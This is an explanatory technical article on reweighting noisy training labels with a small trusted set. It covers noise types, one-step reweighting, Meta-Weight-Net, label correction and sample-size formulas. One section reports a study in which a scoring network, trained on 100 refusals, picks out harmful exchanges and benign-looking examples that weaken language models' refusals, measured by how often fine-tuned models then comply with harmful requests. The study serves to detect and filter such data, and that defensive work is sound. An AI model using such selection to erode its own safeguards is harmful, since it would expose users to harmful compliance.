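# How many trusted labels are needed to reweight noisy training data

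## Noisy labels, trusted sets and three meanings of "minimum size"

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It usually learns from labeled examples, such as a photograph labeled "cat". The people and programs that write these labels make mistakes, and labels that may be wrong are called noisy. Large training sets contain many noisy labels because their builders save money by hiring non-experts, taking labels from the text around web images or, more recently, having a language model write them. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

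Checking every label by hand would fix the problem, but few projects have the resources to do it. It takes less work to check a small set of examples, called the trusted set, and use it to set how much each remaining example counts in training. This method, called reweighting, multiplies each example's loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by a weight, so that suspect examples influence the model less. The practical question is how small the trusted set can be.

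The running example is a set of 10,000 images in ten classes, with 1,000 truly in each class and 40% of the labels wrong in every class. Nobody knows which 6,000 labels are right and which 4,000 are wrong. The set is a fifth of the size of the training set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs used in many of this field's experiments. The error rate is high but plausible. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel CIFAR-10's training images, with three workers labelling each image. Using a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers had given one produced a set with 40.21% of its labels wrong, while taking a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.03%.

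### How wrong labels do harm

Wrong labels scattered at random would largely cancel out for a simple model, but a large neural network has enough parameters to store them one by one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. The networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, several of them at 100%, while their accuracy on new images stayed near 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. When the team corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the error on new images rose with the share corrupted.

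*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise the noise later. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) showed the same on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it later reproduced the wrong labels.

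Liu and colleagues trace the change to the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. An image's pull on a class depends on the gap between the probability the network gives that class and the value in the label, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest. Suppose the network cannot tell the 1,000 cats of the running example apart. At the start it gives every class a probability of 0.1. The 600 correctly labelled cats each pull "cat" upwards with a strength of 0.9, for a total of 540, while the 400 mislabelled cats each pull it down with a strength of 0.1, for a total of 40. So the network learns to recognise cats. As its probability for "cat" rises, the correct labels pull less and the wrong ones more, until the two sides balance at 0.6, with a total pull of 240 each. Learning would stop there, with "cat" still the most probable class. But a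 large network can tell the images apart, even if only by a patch of background, so it keeps lowering its loss by fitting each mislabelled image separately.

Memorising wrong labels does not help a network classify new images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels. As training went on, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another. In a real dataset, a network also learns real patterns, so memorising errors does only partial damage, but the damage is still large. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, ordinary training reached 92.92% accuracy with CIFAR-10's original labels and 77.69% with the set that was 40.21% wrong.

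### Noise rate, transition matrix and types of noise

The noise rate is the share of training examples whose recorded label is wrong, 40% in the running example. Not all papers count it this way. Zhang and colleagues "corrupt" a label by replacing it with one drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, about one draw in ten gives the true class, so 40% corruption leaves only about 36% of the labels wrong.

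A single rate also leaves out where the wrong labels go. The transition matrix records that. It has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is

T_ij = P(recorded label = j | true label = i).

Every row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the chances of a right label. Three types of noise can give the 1,000 cats the same 40% error rate:

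| Type of noise | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 600 | about 44 | about 44 |
| Class-dependent | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Input-dependent: 500 sharp images | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Input-dependent: 500 blurred images | 100 | 400 | 0 |

Uniform noise spreads the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. "Cat" then appears 600 times and each wrong label about 44 times, and "cat" would remain the most common label for cats until the noise rate reached 90%. Class-dependent noise sends errors to particular classes, usually similar ones. In this case "cat" appears 600 times and "dog" 400 times, and the two would be tied at a noise rate of 50%.

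Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, and replaced some of its training labels with wrong ones. Uniform errors had no detectable effect on accuracy at a rate of 10%, but lowered it by 3.4 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 40%. When each wrong label was instead the option most easily confused with the right one, a rate of 20% lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. These results come from single runs on synthetic text. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of concentrating errors on one option from the effect of that option being a plausible mistake.

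With input-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the example, as with the blurred cats in the table. Averaged over sharp and blurred images, the row is 600 cats and 400 dogs, the same as the class-dependent row, so one matrix for the whole dataset cannot show that the sharp images are all labeled correctly and four in five of the blurred ones are wrong. A separate matrix T(x) for every input x would show this, but *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) points out that the data do not determine T(x) without further assumptions.

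Human errors look like this last type. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters by appearance and found that the workers' error patterns differed between clusters far more than chance would allow. They then made artificial errors with the same average matrix as the human ones. At the 40% noise rate, ordinary training scored 9.00 points lower with the human labels than with the artificial ones. They attribute the gap to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images, where a network memorises the mistake more readily. Much of the literature uses artificial noise, so its results may somewhat overstate how well methods work on real data.

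### The trusted set and its jobs

A trusted set is a small set of examples whose labels people have verified. Papers also call it the clean set, the meta set or the clean validation set. It is useful because noisy data alone don't show why an example has a high loss. The example may be mislabelled, in which case it should count for less, or it may belong to a rare class, in which case it should count for more. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) conclude from this conflict, in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, that the problem is ill-defined without an unbiased reference.

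Verified labels can do several jobs:

- They can set weights. Ren and colleagues raise the weight of training examples that help the model on the trusted set and cut the weight of those that do not.
- They can be used to estimate error rates. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate the transition matrix from the trusted examples of each class and correct the training loss with it. The need for such a sample has not gone away with newer sources of labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), which deals with finding names in text, reports no common pattern in the mistakes of the language models that wrote its labels, and notes that measuring the pattern takes a small clean set.
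- They can train the model directly, either alone or in a round of fine-tuning after training on the noisy labels. Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, warn that a model trained only on so few examples easily overfits, meaning that it fits them and fails on new ones.
- They can guide the choice of settings, such as the learning rate or the moment to stop training.
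- They can test the finished model.

The same label can serve several of these purposes, but the final test needs separate labels. A score on examples already used to choose the weights or settings will overstate how well the model does on new data.

This makes published sizes easy to misread. The 1,000 clean images that Ren and colleagues report are the ones that set the weights. They chose the settings of the rival methods on another 5,000 images with noisy labels, and CIFAR-10 already includes 10,000 correctly labelled test images. A team that starts from its own noisy data has no such test set, so it has to verify one and count those labels too.

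### Stating a size

The size of a trusted set is only clear when it is given as a total, a number per class and a share of the training data. In the running example, one hundred trusted images are 10 per class and 1% of the training data. With a hundred classes they would be 1 per class, and in a training set of a million images they would be 0.01% of the data.

Which of the three meanings matters depends on the task. An overall noise rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so its precision depends on the total number of trusted examples. A transition matrix has a row for every class, and estimating each row uses only the trusted examples of that class. With 10 verified cats, a simple count of how many are labeled "dog" can only give a rate of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, which is too coarse to estimate a true rate of 4.4%. The trusted share of the data matters most for comparing the cost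 of checking labels with the cost of the dataset, but it can be badly misleading as a guide to statistical precision.

Papers differ in which number they fix. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the share, which they call the trusted fraction: the trusted examples divided by all the training examples, trusted and untrusted. Ren and colleagues fix the total in one experiment and the number per class in another. CIFAR-10 and its sister benchmark CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, each hold 50,000 training images, so the sizes convert as follows:

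| Setting | Total | Per class | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, uniform noise, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 100 | 2% |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| Ren and colleagues, all errors into one class, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 0.2% |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, smallest trusted fraction, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 250 | 5% |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 25 | 5% |

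The number of trusted labels per class is an average unless someone samples each class separately. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a random draw of 100 images will miss that class about 37% of the time.

### Three meanings of "minimum"

Suppose a paper announces that a certain number of trusted labels is enough. Enough for what? There are at least three answers.

The break-even size is the trusted-set size above which reweighting beats ordinary training on the noisy labels. Ordinary training uses no verified labels, so its accuracy doesn't change with the size of the trusted set, but it does depend on how well the training was run. Because networks memorise wrong labels late in training, a network stopped at a good moment is harder to beat than one trained to the end.

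Even when reweighting passes break-even, a simpler method might get more out of the same labels. The winning range is the range of trusted-set sizes in which reweighting beats other uses of those labels, such as fine-tuning on them. The performance of these alternatives also changes as the set grows, so the range can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and it can be empty.

The saturation size is the size beyond which more trusted labels stop helping the reweighting method. Finding it requires a threshold for what counts as no longer helping, for instance a gain of less than half a point from doubling the set, but no comparison with another method.

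Some invented accuracies for the running example show how far apart the three can lie:

| Trusted images | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Fine-tuning on the trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| 50 | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| 200 | 70% | 78% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 80% | 85% |

Break-even falls between 10 and 50 images. The winning range includes 200 images but not 50 or 1,000. Reweighting saturates at about 1,000 images, by which point fine-tuning has overtaken it and is still improving. This one table could therefore support a minimum of 50, 200 or 1,000, depending on which meaning of "minimum" is used.

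Real accuracies also vary more between runs than invented ones. Two of Khan and Misri's runs, with 564 training rows each and different random seeds, ended 2.3 points apart. A gap that large could move any of the three minimums in the table, so finding them requires repeated runs at each size.

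## How reweighting methods use the trusted set

These minimums depend on how a method turns a few hundred trusted labels into weights for thousands of examples. Most methods look for weights that produce a model with low loss on the trusted set, but they differ in what they adjust. Some give every training example its own weight, some learn a single rule for turning an example's loss into a weight, and some change the labels instead.

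### One optimisation inside another

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, f_i(θ) for its loss on training example i, w_i for the weight of that example and G(θ) for its average loss on the trusted set. Ren and colleagues write the task as two linked problems:

Training with given weights: θ*(w) = the θ that minimises w_1 f_1(θ) + … + w_N f_N(θ)

Choosing the weights: w* = the w, with no negative entries, that minimises G(θ*(w))

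Researchers call this bilevel optimisation because each candidate set of weights can be judged only after training a model with it. Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights, which make training unstable because the model could keep lowering its total loss by getting a negatively weighted example more and more wrong.

Nobody solves this exactly for a large network. The running example has 10,000 weights, and measuring how a change in just one of them affects the finished model would take a complete training run.

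### The one-step method

Ren and colleagues measure the effect of the weights after a single training step instead of a complete training run. Each step uses a batch, which is a small random group of examples. The method calculates how slightly increasing each example's weight would change the trusted loss immediately after that step.

Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i. A trial update with weights ε_1 to ε_n and step size α moves the parameters to

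θ̂(ε) = θ − α(ε_1 g_1 + … + ε_n g_n).

Every ε starts at zero, so the trial update doesn't actually move the model. Its purpose is to express the new parameters as a function of the weights, which makes it possible to differentiate the trusted loss with respect to each weight. By the chain rule,

dG/dε_i = −α (v · g_i),

where v is the average gradient on the trusted set. The dot product v · g_i, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results, is the alignment score of example i. A positive score means that a small step on example i also lowers the trusted loss, and a negative score means that it raises it.

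To get from scores to weights, the method replaces every negative score with zero and divides by the total:

w_i = max(v · g_i, 0) / Σ_j max(v · g_j, 0).

The division makes the weights add up to 1, as they would if each of the n examples had the weight 1/n. It also cancels α and any other constant that multiplies every score, so there is no new setting to tune. As a side effect, each weight depends on the other examples in the batch, so the same image can get a larger weight among poor examples than among good ones.

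One full step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted examples. If the trusted set is small, use all of it.
2. Compute the loss on each training example, multiply each loss by a weight of zero and take the trial step.
3. Compute the average trusted loss after the trial step and differentiate it with respect to each weight.
4. Set negative scores to zero and divide by the sum. If no score is positive, leave all the weights at zero.
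5. Update the model with the weighted training loss, then discard the weights.

Ren and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times as long as ordinary training, based on counting passes through the network rather than timing a run. The extra time goes to processing the trusted batch and differentiating back through the trial step, and a smaller trusted batch would reduce it. Patil, Boardley and colleagues (2024), in *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, repeat the estimate without measuring it. On a task with photographs of skin lesions, they trained the reweighted model for 8 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 20. If the estimate is right, the reweighted model still used slightly more computation.

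The method is guaranteed never to raise the trusted loss if standard smoothness conditions hold, the step size is small enough, and every step uses the whole trusted set. This guarantee covers only the trusted examples, so the weights can still overfit them, lowering their loss without lowering the loss on new clean data. Ren and colleagues expect less overfitting than from training on the trusted set alone, because the model still learns from the larger training set. The formula partly supports this expectation, since each update can only combine the gradients of examples in the training batch, in proportions set by the trusted set.

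### Three points worked by hand

A small example shows what the scores can and cannot detect. Take a linear model that predicts θ · x from two input numbers, with the loss ½(θ · x − y)², where y is the label. The gradient is (θ · x − y)x. If the model starts at θ = (0, 0), this is simply −yx, and the alignment score of a training point i with a trusted point v becomes

score = y_v y_i (x_v · x_i).

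The labels determine the sign of y_v y_i, and the inputs determine how much that product counts toward the score. Suppose the only trusted point is (1, 0), labelled +1, and we later add a second, (0, 1), also labelled +1. The score is then the average of the scores each trusted point gives on its own.

| Training point | Recorded label | Score, one trusted point | Weight | Score, two trusted points | Weight |
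|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0.2) | +1, right | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| B (0.9, −0.1) | −1, wrong | −0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| C (0, 1) | +1, right | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

With one trusted point, the method works on A and B. Both lie close to the trusted point, so the product of each one's label and the trusted label determines how the method weights it. A's label matches the trusted label, but B's does not. With equal weights and a step size of 1, B almost cancels A, and the model moves to about (0.03, 0.43), where it predicts 0.03 for the trusted point instead of 1. A reweighted step of the same size takes the model to (1, 0.2), where it predicts exactly 1.

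C also gets a weight of zero, although its label is right. Its input has nothing in common with the trusted point's, so the dot product would be zero even if C had the wrong label, −1. A zero weight can therefore mean either that the trusted set provides no evidence about a point or that the point isn't useful. Adding the second trusted point provides evidence about C, which then gets almost half of the total weight.

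The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted set is worth, calculated by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. With one trusted point, it is 1 because only A has a nonzero weight. With two, it is 1.1² / (0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1.98, close to the maximum of 2 for two correctly labelled points.

Deep networks behave similarly. Ren and colleagues show that in a simple multi-layer network, the score is a sum over layers. Each term multiplies the similarity of the training and trusted examples' inputs to that layer by the similarity of their error signals. So a trusted photo of a cat indoors may be of little use for scoring training images of cats in long grass, if the network represents the two differently. The average gradient v is also estimated from a sample, so with few trusted examples even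 the sign of a score can be wrong.

### Learning one curve for all examples

The one-step method computes weights from scratch for each batch, without carrying over evidence from earlier ones. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proposed accumulating that evidence in a small second network, which takes an example's loss as its only input and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and 301 parameters in all.

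Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier takes a trial step with the current weights, the weighting network changes its parameters so as to lower the trusted loss after that step, and the classifier then takes the real step with the new weights. If V(L; Θ) is the weight that the small network with parameters Θ gives to a loss L, the change in Θ is

Θ ← Θ + (αβ/n) Σ_j s_j ∂V(L_j; Θ)/∂Θ,

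where β is the step size for the small network and s_j is again an alignment score, this time with the trusted gradient taken after the trial step. A positive score for example j raises the curve at the loss L_j, and a negative score lowers it there. Each score thus affects every example with a similar loss, which averages out some of the error in the individual scores.

At the start, A, B and C all have a loss of 0.5, so any function of the loss gives them equal weights. After one equally weighted step, their losses are about 0.39, 0.49 and 0.16. A single trusted point at (1, 0) now raises the curve near A's loss and lowers it near B's. The advantage is that C would get a large weight even though no trusted point resembles it, since a smooth curve that falls between losses of 0.39 and 0.49 will probably be high at 0.16 too. However, a mislabelled example and a rare but correct one with equal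 losses must always get equal weights.

Earlier methods fixed in advance whether an example's weight should rise or fall with its loss. Shu and colleagues found that this direction could be learned from the trusted set. The learned weight rose with the loss when classes were very unequal in size and fell when labels were noisy. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, they used 7,000 verified images as the trusted set, and the weight rose with the loss at low losses and fell at high ones.

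Shu and colleagues tested Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 trusted images. With 40% of the labels redrawn at random, ordinary training reached 68.07% accuracy and Meta-Weight-Net reached 89.27%. When every label was correct, weighting lowered accuracy by about a point, from 95.60% to 94.52%. They also tracked the weights of ten mislabelled images through training. The weights settled down under Meta-Weight-Net but kept fluctuating under the method of Ren and colleagues.

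### Rewriting the labels

Reweighting can at best remove a mislabelled image from training. In the running example, perfect weights would leave 6,000 usable images out of 10,000, and at a noise rate of 90% they would leave 1,000. The discarded images are still good photographs of cats and dogs, and a method that could correct their labels would train on all 10,000.

Meta label correction, the method of Zheng and colleagues, tries to correct the recorded labels. A correction network takes the classifier's internal representation of an image and the image's recorded label, and returns a probability for every class, for example 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The classifier trains on these probabilities instead of the recorded label. The bilevel problem has the same form as before, except that the outer optimisation now adjusts the correction network so that a classifier trained on its corrections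 has low loss on the trusted set.

Zheng and colleagues also approximate the effect of a correction over several classifier updates rather than one, which helped when the noise rate was above about 60% and made little difference at lower rates. They split each batch of trusted examples in two, using one part to guide the corrections and adding the other to the training data with its verified labels. This matters for counting labels because some of the method's accuracy may come from training directly on the trusted set.

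*Learning to Purify Noisy Labels via Meta Soft Label Corrector* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2020) describes a lighter version that limits each corrected label to a mixture of the recorded label, the classifier's current prediction and the previous corrected label. Two small networks set the proportions, and both take only losses as input. Correction starts after 80 passes through the data, when the classifier's predictions are good enough to use. The corrected label cannot introduce a class that neither the recorded label nor the classifier has suggested, so the method depends on the classifier being right about many of the mislabelled images.

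On Clothing1M, Zheng and colleagues report 75.78% accuracy for meta label correction and 73.72% for Meta-Weight-Net. The comparison may be unfair, because Shu and colleagues reported the same 73.72% with 7,000 verified images, while Zheng and colleagues list a clean set of 50,000. If Zheng and colleagues copied the older result, part of the two-point gain could come from having about seven times as many trusted labels.

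### How much each method has to learn

The trusted set has to pin down very different numbers of quantities in these methods. For ten classes, they are roughly as follows:

| Method | What the trusted set determines | Number of quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Loss correction (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Entries of the transition matrix | 90 |
| Meta-Weight-Net (Shu and colleagues) | Parameters of the curve from loss to weight | 301 |
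| Soft label corrector (Wu and colleagues) | Parameters of two mixing networks | about 600, if each has one hidden layer of 100 units |
| One-step reweighting (Ren and colleagues) | One weight per training example | 10,000 in the running example |
| Meta label correction (Zheng and colleagues) | Parameters of the correction network | about 18,400 |

With ten classes, the transition matrix has 100 entries, but only 90 are free because each row must add up to 1. The number of free entries rises to 9,900 with a hundred classes, while Meta-Weight-Net still has 301 parameters.

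The last column does not show how many labels are needed. The one-step method computes all 10,000 weights from one average trusted gradient and the training examples' own gradients, so the weights cannot take arbitrary values. Solving the bilevel problem exactly would let them vary far more freely. With 100 trusted images and 10,000 adjustable weights, many different weightings would probably fit the trusted set about equally well, and the trusted loss would not show which of them works on new images.

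Large correction networks can also work with few trusted labels. Zheng and colleagues' correction network for text has about 1.3 million parameters, yet they trained it with 400 trusted examples on a set of news articles. It averaged 85.27% accuracy, against 75.91% for Meta-Weight-Net. Those averages favour correction because they include noise rates at which very few recorded labels are right, so reweighting has almost no correctly labelled examples to keep. Even so, the results show that the parameter count alone does not determine how many trusted labels are needed.

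How well a weighting network works also depends on the information it receives and the noise in its training signal. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) examines why these networks often perform worse than expected. Its training sets mixed real and computer-generated images, and its trusted images came from the same kind of data as the test set. The weights were therefore meant to favor useful images rather than correctly labeled ones, but the mathematics is the same.

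Du and colleagues trace much of the trouble to competition between examples. When weights are shares of a fixed total, an example gains weight only if its alignment score exceeds the current weighted average. As high-scoring examples gain weight, they raise that average, which makes it harder for the others to keep their share. They prove that if the scores never changed, one example would end up with all the weight. In practice, an example's score falls once the model has learned it, and a network gives smoother weights than the theory assumes. Still, in batches of 64 or 256 images, a single image took between 5% and 25% of the total weight. If one image in 64 has 25% of the weight and the rest share the remainder equally, the effective sample size of the batch is 14.

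Because so much depends on one image, the weighting network's update changes a lot from batch to batch. Du and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio about ten times lower in these updates than in the classifier's. Training without weights gave an average accuracy of 68.26%. Their weighting network raised this to 70.96% with batches of 64 and to 73.75% with batches of 1,024. They also gave the network information besides the loss, such as each image's distance from its nearest trusted images. When they gave it only the loss, as in Meta-Weight-Net, accuracy fell to 69.85%.

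These choices can determine whether a trusted set is large enough. With five trusted images per class, Meta-Weight-Net averaged 57.01% on three datasets, slightly below the 57.76% from training without weights. The improved network reached 61.48% with the same images.

### Selecting training data for language models

Developers now use the same idea to choose training text for large language models. They usually look for examples that will teach a desired behaviour, rather than correctly labelled ones, because many instructions have no single right answer. The trusted set consists of samples of that behaviour, such as refusals of harmful requests, and developers discard training examples that receive low weights.

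*Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, October 2026), a preprint by two of the same researchers and a colleague, describes how earlier systems handled the computation. Differentiating through even one update of a language model takes about three backward passes, each of which computes gradients for the whole model. DataRater differentiates through eight updates but needs 64 specialised chips. ScaleBiO uses two backward passes, and SEAL one, at some loss of quality.

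ScaleBiO avoids differentiating through an update by comparing two copies of the language model, one trained on the training data alone and the other on the trusted set as well. If the second copy has a much lower loss on training example i, that example probably resembles the trusted data. ScaleBiO chooses the weights that maximize the weighted average of these reductions in loss, Δ_i.

Du and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a network that has to score examples, because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on its largest term. If three examples have differences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the optimum gives the first a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the good second example gets the same weight as the poor third one. Longer training therefore erases distinctions the network had already learned. They also argue that this loss makes the network favour whichever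 feature is easiest to learn, though their proof covers only a simple linear scorer early in training.

Their alternative, TESS, first trains the two copies, then freezes them and computes every Δ_i. A small network then learns to predict these differences by minimising the average squared error, so its best outputs for the three examples are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Because the network uses general features of an example, it can also score examples it wasn't trained on.

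For a controlled test, Du and colleagues mixed 2,575 school mathematics problems with 1,125 harmful exchanges and used 100 refusals as the trusted set. They then checked how many of the 1,125 lowest-scoring examples were harmful. Random selection would be about 30% accurate. The network trained with the new loss was 98.58% accurate, and 97.96% accurate on a second mixture not used in training. With the ScaleBiO loss, accuracy rose and then fell to around 60%.

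They then added artificial features that identified the harmful examples in the first mixture but were misleading in the second. Late in training, the new loss still detected 84.97% of the harmful examples in the second mixture, compared with 46.31% for the old loss in the same set-up.

A harder test used two public collections of instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, in which few examples are openly harmful but some that look harmless still weaken a model's refusals when it trains on them. Du and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests, with a higher rate meaning better detection. The compliance rate averaged 29.29% with random selection, 42.61% with the best hand-designed score and 53.64% with TESS. When they trained the scoring network on one collection and applied it to the other,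 TESS still reached 48.51%, while networks trained with the ScaleBiO and SEAL losses did worse than random selection. All of these runs used 100 trusted refusals, so they don't show whether 20 would have been enough.

The scoring network even did better than the Δ_i scores it was trained to predict. On one of the language models, ranking examples by the network's predictions gave a rate of 59.16%, compared with 41.01% when ranking them directly by Δ_i. Du and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out errors in the individual differences. If so, it has the same advantage that Meta-Weight-Net gets from sharing one curve among all examples.

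To save computation, they also trained the scoring network with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and used the network's choices for a 7-billion-parameter model. This was about six times faster and kept 78% of the average rate. But random selection alone achieves part of that rate, and using the small model kept only about 57% of the improvement over random selection.

The last test measured how well the network finds useful examples rather than harmful ones. The network learned from 50,000 examples in a general instruction dataset, then selected from all 197,000 to improve a model at either mathematics or programming. In mathematics, average accuracy was 23.87% with the selected data, 15.15% with random data and 21.25% with data chosen by the best hand-designed score. In programming, with a trusted set of 16 problems, the average success rate was 29.05% with the selected data and 27.93%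 with random data, a difference of fewer than two of the 148 test problems.

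## Calculating a size before labelling

A team usually has to choose the size of its trusted set before training. Four calculations can help, and most need only a guess at one or two properties of the data. They estimate how often a weight has the wrong sign, how likely a class is to be missing from the set, how precisely the set can measure error rates, and how well the trusted loss predicts the loss on new data. For the running example, the calculations give sizes from a few dozen labels to several thousand.

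### Weights with the wrong sign

The one-step method gives an image a weight only if its alignment score is positive. That score equals the average of m separate dot products, one for each trusted example. Suppose that for correctly labelled training images these single-pair scores have a positive mean μ and a standard deviation s. The average of m independent scores has the same mean and a standard deviation of s/√m. If it roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance that it comes out negative is

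Φ(−μ√m / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Holding this chance to 5% takes

m = (1.645 s/μ)²

trusted examples. That is 68 if s is five times μ and 271 if s is ten times μ.

| Trusted examples | Wrong signs if s/μ = 5 | Wrong signs if s/μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 68 | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 2% | 16% |
| 271 | under 0.1% | 5% |

This model is illustrative, and the two ratios are assumptions rather than measurements. Some of the spread comes from having several classes. Suppose a correctly labelled cat scores 1 with every trusted cat and 0 with every other trusted image. If a tenth of the trusted images are cats, the scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a ratio of 3. With a hundred equal classes, the ratio is about 10. Real scores also vary within a class, which adds to the spread. A team can estimate its own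 ratio from a pilot set of perhaps 50 trusted images by treating each in turn as the training image and taking the dot product of its gradient with each of the other 49. The ratio will change as the model learns, so it is worth measuring more than once.

Reweighting may be useful even when far more than 5% of the signs are wrong. Suppose mislabelled images have a mean score of −μ and the same spread as correctly labelled ones. With 100 trusted images and a ratio of 10, about 5,050 of the 6,000 correctly labelled images in the running example and about 630 of the 4,000 mislabelled ones would keep a positive weight. The noise rate among the images still in use would fall from 40% to about 11%.

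The model's main weakness is that every training image is scored against the same trusted set, so the errors are correlated. If they were independent, a 5% error rate would mean that close to 300 of the 6,000 correctly labelled images lost their weight every time. But if most of the trusted cats happen to be indoor photographs, many outdoor cats may lose their weight together. One trusted set could cause almost no errors, while another could remove a large part of a class. The 5% is an average over all the trusted sets the team might have drawn, so it doesn't show how many errors an unlucky set could cause. Training for longer doesn't help, because each step uses the same trusted images.

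Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, analyse how much the gradient that sets the weights would change if someone drew the data again. They prove that its variance is at most

A/m + B/n,

where m is the number of trusted examples, n is the number of training examples, and A and B depend on how steep and how curved the losses are. The number of training steps behind each gradient does not appear in this bound. The proof for the step-by-step methods used here requires a training loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have.

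Zhou and colleagues reduce the variance by splitting the data into training and validation parts several times and averaging the resulting gradients. In their bound, averaging over ten splits cuts the variance to a tenth. But the proof assumes that the splits are independent. They all reuse the same data, so splitting 100 trusted images many times cannot provide as much information as checking 1,000 images.

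### Missing classes

A trusted set gives no direct evidence about a class that it doesn't contain. If a class makes up a share q of the data, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − q, and m independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^m.

If a class has a 1% share, 100 draws have a 37% chance of missing it, as in the earlier example, and it takes 299 draws to bring that chance below 5%. For a class with share q, it takes about 3/q draws.

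Covering every class takes more draws than covering one, because any of the classes could be missed. Adding up the chances of missing each class gives an upper limit on the chance of missing at least one. To keep that limit below 5%, a team needs 51 draws for ten equal-sized classes and 757 for a hundred.

One example per class may also be too few to be useful. In 1,000 draws, a class with a 1% share appears ten times on average, but it has about a 46% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Being 95% sure of getting at least ten examples takes about 1,570 draws.

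Picking ten images from each true class would require fewer checks, but nobody knows the true classes until someone has checked the labels. A team can pick by recorded label instead. With uniform noise in the running example, 600 of the 1,000 images labelled "cat" are cats, so checking 17 images with that label should yield about ten cats. This works less well for a rare class whose members mostly carry other labels. It can also give the trusted set a different mix of classes from the real data. If it does, the team has to correct for the difference when it averages the trusted loss.

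The formula applies to any group with a known share. The 500 blurred cats from the earlier example of input-dependent noise make up 5% of the running dataset, so 59 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one. But a team can only use the formula for groups it has thought of. The draws must also be random samples of the data the model will be used on, so the formula does not hold if annotators skip the images they find hard.

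### Error rates from counting labels

Estimating a transition matrix takes more than one example per class. Suppose a share p of all cats carry a wrong label, and a team counts the wrong labels among m randomly chosen cats. The standard error of the counted share is

√(p(1 − p)/m).

At p = 0.4, the standard error is 0.155 with 10 cats and 0.049 with 100. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of 0.05 requires 369 cats. Doing the same for all ten classes requires 3,690 images, more than a third of the running dataset. If the team wants only the overall noise rate, 369 images in total are enough.

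Less common mistakes are harder to measure. Under uniform noise, each wrong label appears on about 4.4% of cats. A given wrong label has about a 64% chance of not appearing among 10 verified cats. Measuring its rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,600 cats, but the running dataset contains only 1,000.

These figures describe the precision of the matrix, not how much precision the final model needs. They also rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when the expected count is only one or two.

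### Averaging probabilities instead of counting

Gold Loss Correction, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, can estimate the matrix from fewer trusted images. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the noisy data to predict the recorded label. For each image, the network returns a probability for every label it might carry.
2. Run this network on the trusted images and average its probabilities within each true class. The average for the cats is the "cat" row of the matrix.
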